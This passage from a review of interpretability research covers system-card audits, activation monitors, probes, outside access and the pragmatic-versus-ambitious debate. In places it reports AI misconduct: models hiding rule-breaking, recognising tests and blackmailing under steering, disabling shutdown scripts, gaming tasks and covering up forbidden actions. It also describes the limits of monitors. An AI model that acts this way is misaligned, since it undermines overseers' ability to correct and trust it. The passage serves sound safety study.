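Developers publish their audit results in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model, and these now regularly include internal readouts. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, says that interpretability tools often revealed representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further, saying its analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

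The wording is stronger than such evidence usually supports. As with the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a representation of rule-breaking may be active because the text is about rule-breaking. A useful control would have the model perform the same action with permission. If the representation disappeared, it would track the violation and not just the type of action. Even then, it might not influence what the model does.

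The readouts also seem to have influenced Anthropic's overall judgement less than the incidents did. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and gave the recent incidents as the reason.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the trend also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, which don't depend on written reasoning.

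The compute NLAs require is an obstacle to using them in this way. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and infeasible to describe every token while a production model goes through reinforcement learning. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it had about 481 million transcripts to scan, and it scanned their text.

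Probes need little computation per activation, so they are well suited to continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is gaming its task. Since probes often do worse on unfamiliar data, the important test is their performance on tasks and models their developers did not choose. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

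### Published successes and outside access

Most public information about these audits comes from case studies that developers selected. Suppose auditors use an NLA on 50 strange behaviours, form a hypothesis about each, and confirm five. A paper that presents only those five would make the tool look as if it were always right, though its success rate was 10%. The language-switching case shows that an NLA can lead auditors to a cause, but not how often it does.

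Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The nearest equivalent for NLAs is a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs did not help to predict what had caused unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. The long agent runs in Anthropic's incidents add another selection effect. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions, so investigators have to choose where to use an NLA, and they are likely to choose places where they already expect to find something.

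Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of the model's written reasoning. Repeating the NLA and lens analyses would require the model's activations, which only Anthropic has. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for such models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released code and lenses, with a public demonstration on an open Qwen model. Success on an open model shows that a method can work, but it can't confirm what a closed model represented during a particular incident.

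Reviewers without access to a model can still check its documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, and explicitly doesn't evaluate the models. Outside testers' access has also varied. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the British institute before release.

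Two arrangements would go further. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check a claim about a model's internal state only if their access includes the activations and the tools to read them.

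## What carries over from small models to frontier models

The studies in this table, all described earlier, run from a one-layer network to Claude models whose sizes Anthropic has not published.

| Study | Model | Question | Share explained | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | How does it add modulo 113? | 433 neurons replaced by formulas, with a 3% rise in loss | Removing each frequency; all 12,769 inputs |
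| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | How does it choose a name in one kind of sentence? | 87% of the logit difference, with the MLPs left in place | Replacing all other heads with averages |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2023 | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | How does it get from an answer to its letter? | 80% of the direct positive contributions | Patching; new labels, where the account partly failed |
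| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Why does it continue this prompt this way? | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Suppressing and swapping latents |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Which unspoken concepts is it using? | At most 10% of the variance beyond random directions | Swapping concepts, which changed 70% of two-step answers |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | What does this activation contain? | 60–80% of the variance | Rebuilding the activation from the text |

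The percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared. What researchers try to explain has changed as models have grown. Nanda and colleagues explained a whole algorithm on every possible input. The GPT-2 study covered one kind of sentence, and the Chinchilla study covered only the last step of answering a question. Lindsey and colleagues explained one prompt at a time, and the two studies from 2026 mostly describe what a model represents at a given token, not the steps that produced it.

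The table can't show that size alone caused this, because researchers also changed their methods and chose harder behaviours. Comparisons that use the same method give mixed results. The number of neurons needed per token rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, which makes a full account longer. But some structure seems to become easier to find in larger models. The Jacobian lens worked on Claude and failed on GPT-2, and swapping a concept changed more answers in Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

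The simplest interventions have carried over best. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

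However, the 8% figure depends on the choice of vector. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail. Google DeepMind notes that the vector that did might have contained some misalignment of its own, but considers this unlikely here.

### Five causes of the gap

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and even large ones may miss most concepts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features would cover about 3% of the concepts, but roughly two-thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary for that model were dead, so the coverage is closer to 1%.

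Understanding circuits also takes human time. A trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand a typical attribution graph, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At an hour and a half each, a million circuits would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 working years. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on this kind of research. If 150 of them did nothing else, they would need five years for one model, and developers replace their models much sooner.

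Errors accumulate with depth. If a substitute for each layer preserved 99% of what matters, 83% would remain after 18 layers and 37% after 100. Real errors don't multiply this neatly, because later layers can correct some and amplify others, but the replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer model matched the original on only half of the test prompts. Google DeepMind sees no sign that the approximation error of dictionaries is disappearing. Larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones left in their error, so the error isn't just noise from overlapping directions.

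Most circuit methods assume that the computation runs in one pass from input to output. Long reasoning and agent transcripts break this assumption because the model runs once for every token it writes. Each token is randomly sampled, so no derivative passes through that step, and a second attempt may produce a different text. When an agent calls tools, outside events also affect what the model does next.

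A project supervised by the DeepMind team got around this by working with sentences. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's token probabilities with those of its base model and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They then generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that training had largely taught the model when to use an ability it already had. The result helps explain a long computation, but not how either model carries out any single step.

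Closed weights limit who can check explanations of a model's behaviour. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Methods that use the model's internals took a lot of resources at that size, so the team read its written reasoning and edited the prompt instead. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind could only speculate about the reason, because it had no access to those models.

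Access to training data can matter as much as access to weights. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes its models along with the data and code behind them. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in one of these models to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Only Anthropic could have searched the training data for the source of the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6.

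### Where research agents help

AI agents have done the most to reduce the hours of human work. Language models now label hundreds of thousands of latents and neurons, and Goodfire's agents also ran experiments on neurons before describing them. In the auditing game, an agent using a natural language autoencoder traced habits planted in a model to their common cause. Google DeepMind counts agent-run investigations among the field's real achievements but gives no figures for the time saved. Cammarata's plan for studying neurons directly also includes experiments "at agentic scale".

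These gains are largest where software can score the result, for example by checking whether a label predicts activations. In 2025, researchers still had to group the latents in an attribution graph by hand. If a person has to check each explanation, explaining a million circuits will remain a very large job.

Agents can also read transcripts that are too long for people. Finding the cause of a behaviour in those transcripts is harder, and interpretability tools did not make Claude Opus 4.8 any better at it. Agents don't remove the other obstacles. Training a dictionary takes about the same computation whether a person or an agent starts the run, the dictionary still has reconstruction errors, and an outside agent has no more access to a closed model than an outside person does.

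### Anthropic's hope for 2027 and its change of plan

Amodei compares the goal to a medical scan. Developers would examine a finished model for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, then fix the problems they found and scan again. He writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

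In the same essay he expects that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his own estimates, the scan may well come three or more years too late. He asks for more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He thinks the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it for interpretability. That would close only part of the gap.

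In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the preceding year to work that produces useful results within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

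Lindsey's reasons concern both the models and the methods. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to investigate what led to this and explain it publicly. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is well short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems, with a year left to reach it.

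### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

The DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier. It was disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long reasoning. Models had also become more interesting to study because they showed behaviours, such as evaluation awareness, that researchers had previously only predicted.

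The team wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and the proxy task is a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards it. In one example, every item in a training set contains a misleading cue, and the task is to train a model on the unchanged data without it learning the cue. After several methods failed, the researchers found that removing the activation subspaces for the unwanted concepts during training worked.

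Researchers should try simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering before building complicated ones. When exploring open-ended questions, the team aims to find a task that confirms an insight within about two weeks, or to move on if it can't.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shaped this advice. In the first half of 2024 it worked mainly on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from this about whether the technique was useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team also no longer regards toy models, GPT-2 small or models with planted faults as good default settings for research, because their quirks may not generalise to frontier models. It still accepts such projects but holds them to a higher standard.

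A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A reader of the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so demanding a practical purpose may steer people away from the most important science. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true and that its members disagree about it. It replies that interpretability researchers already favour curiosity-driven work, so the next researcher choosing a project should lean towards one with a practical purpose.

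### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing with full reverse-engineering. Gao works at OpenAI and led its study of weight-sparse transformers, but he was giving his personal opinion. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full reverse-engineering to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would be most valuable when different hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

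Gao's other main argument is that if developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models. He expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point.

Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest of these tests. Gao takes this to mean that somewhat weaker tests leave plenty of room to measure progress, though the zero scores also show how far the field is from full understanding.

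As evidence of progress, he notes that the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. His team's sparse models perform roughly similar tasks in complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. He proposes an interpretable GPT-1 as the next goal. GPT-1 dates from 2018 and is about as large as GPT-2 small, so success would mean fully understanding a model of the size in the table's second row.

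Goodfire is more optimistic about existing networks. If Cammarata is right that researchers can read most neurons directly, the compute that dictionaries require and their reconstruction errors would stop being obstacles, but the number of circuits, long transcripts and closed weights would still be. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that the tools for understandable frontier systems can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use, though this is a statement of belief and gives no date.

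Goodfire now has a chance to test its methods on closed models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

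OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but says they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire's work is close to what DeepMind and Anthropic now recommend, though its researchers hope for much fuller understanding.

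### Enough, and in time

The groups agree more about what to fund than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, so some could switch to pragmatic work without ending reverse engineering. The groups disagree about whether partial understanding is enough to make advanced AI safe, and whether researchers can reach full understanding before it is needed.

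Partial understanding can be enough to show that a problem exists. For example, one steering vector cast doubt on the tests of Sonnet 4.5, although nobody knew in detail how the model recognised the tests. Ruling out a problem is much harder, because something in the unexplained part of the model could produce it. The DeepMind team thinks that networks have some legible structure containing the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained or to put limits on its effects. This approach will work if dangerous behaviour comes from the legible part, but nobody has shown that it must.

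One reader of Gao's essay argued that no person could keep every detail of an AI system in mind, and that even a single question can't be answered with certainty without checking that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. This reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are merely more robust. Another worried that developers who use pragmatic tools to train a model against a signal of bad intentions also reward it for hiding that signal, and suggested that a fuller understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

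Google DeepMind wants research to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. Gao gives no date and accepts that full understanding might be impossible. He expects researchers to learn a lot from an interpretable GPT-1 about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. But GPT-3 is more than a thousand times the size of GPT-1, and today's models are more capable still. His approach could reach them in time only if agents took over most of the work, including the checking.
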